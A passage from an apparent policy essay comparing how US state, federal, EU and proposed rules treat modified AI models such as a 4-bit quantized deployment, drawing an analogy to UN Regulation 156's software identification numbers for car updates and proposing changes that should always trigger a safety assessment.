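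The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that includes its criteria for when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. One company could count any change in numerical precision as substantial, while another might count only further training. Both would comply as long as they followed their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

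Letting developers decide what counts as a new model has some merit, because their criteria are public and outsiders can compare them. A legislature would also have struggled in 2025 to write a definition that still made sense a year later. But developers may learn from one another which criteria require the fewest reports.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including in how it treats substantially modified versions. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites both states' laws as already requiring system cards, but neither law makes a developer wait for approval.

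Both laws are aimed at companies that train frontier models. A company that downloads the weights, quantizes them and builds an agent has not trained a frontier model, so it does not have to publish a report.

Federal policy is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order directed agencies to set up a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before a broader release, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

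Those standards could become a modest version of a production certificate if they cover how companies control changes to their models. Because the commitments are voluntary, a developer doesn't have to bring a modified model back for testing. The government can still act in other ways. For example, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a jailbreak, but it did so after the models were released.

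### How cars identify approved software

Car regulators have a more practical way of linking software to an approval. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates in road vehicles. It requires a manufacturer to have its system for managing updates assessed. The resulting certificate, which is similar to a production certificate, lasts up to three years. The authority separately approves each type of vehicle.

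The manufacturer can give the software behind a particular approval an identification number, called an RXSWIN. The X stands for the relevant regulation, so the number for steering, under Regulation 79, is an R79SWIN. It identifies all the software that matters to the steering approval, even if that software is spread over several computers. An inspector can read the number through a standard port in the car.

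Suppose the manufacturer changes how strongly the car steers itself back into its lane. If that change requires an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must also change the number. If an update only corrects the spelling of a message to mechanics, the number can stay the same. In both cases, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects an approved system and record the new version, including data for checking the file, such as a hash.

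The regulation uses a hash to identify the exact file and an RXSWIN to identify the approval that the software belongs to, two things that are easy to confuse in AI. Two cars can have different files under the same RXSWIN if the difference doesn't affect the approval.

An AI regulator could use the same arrangement. The developer would keep hashes of the weights, prompts and safeguards, and one number would cover the approved configuration. Quantizing the model to 4 bits would change the weights' hash, and the developer would have to record whether the change affected the approval. If the regulator approved the 4-bit version, that version would get a new number, which the host could display to customers. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would change the prompt's hash, but the configuration would keep its number.

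The scheme depends on honest assessments. An identification number would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions software, because every car could have carried the correct number for a program designed to cheat. The regulation also relies on the manufacturer controlling the updates, and a developer can't control them once it has published its weights.

### Which rules apply to the test case?

The table shows whether each rule would require a new approval, assessment or report for the 4-bit model with its new prompt and scaffold. The answers depend heavily on who makes the changes.

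| Rule | The original developer makes the changes | A small company makes them to downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Salvador's licence | Perhaps for quantization; for the prompt and scaffold only if the deployment card covers them | No clear duty for the company; the developer should have tested for such changes before release |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes, if the release is general and is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards | No |
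| EU guidelines on models | No new model, but the duty to assess risk continues | No, under the one-third test |
| EU rule on high-risk systems | Only for a high-risk use, if the change affects compliance or purpose | The same |
| California and New York | Only if the modification counts as substantial, largely by the developer's own criteria | No |
| UN Regulation 156, applied by analogy | Yes: the developer must assess and record each update | No |

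Most of the gaps are in the last column. The American rules don't cover the small company because it trained nothing, and the European rule doesn't cover it because it used too little compute. This matters mainly for published weights, where the developer's tests before release become the main protection. Salvador handles this best by requiring tests to use the methods available to people in the planned deployment, including fine-tuning if the weights will be public.

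Compute thresholds also become less useful for deciding which models to regulate. Salvador cites a 2024 projection that the cost of training a model with the capabilities then associated with 10²⁶ operations would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. A dangerous model might then fall below the threshold even before anyone modified it. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may have to replace the compute threshold.

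A regulator could keep the one-third test for large retraining projects and add a short list of changes that always require an assessment, however little compute they use. I would start the list with quantizing to 4 bits or fewer, removing or loosening a safeguard, and giving a model tools that act outside the conversation. Whoever makes the change and offers the result to the public should be responsible for the assessment, unless the developer has already tested that version. A small company could then download an approved 4-bit version, check its hash and use it without applying for anything.
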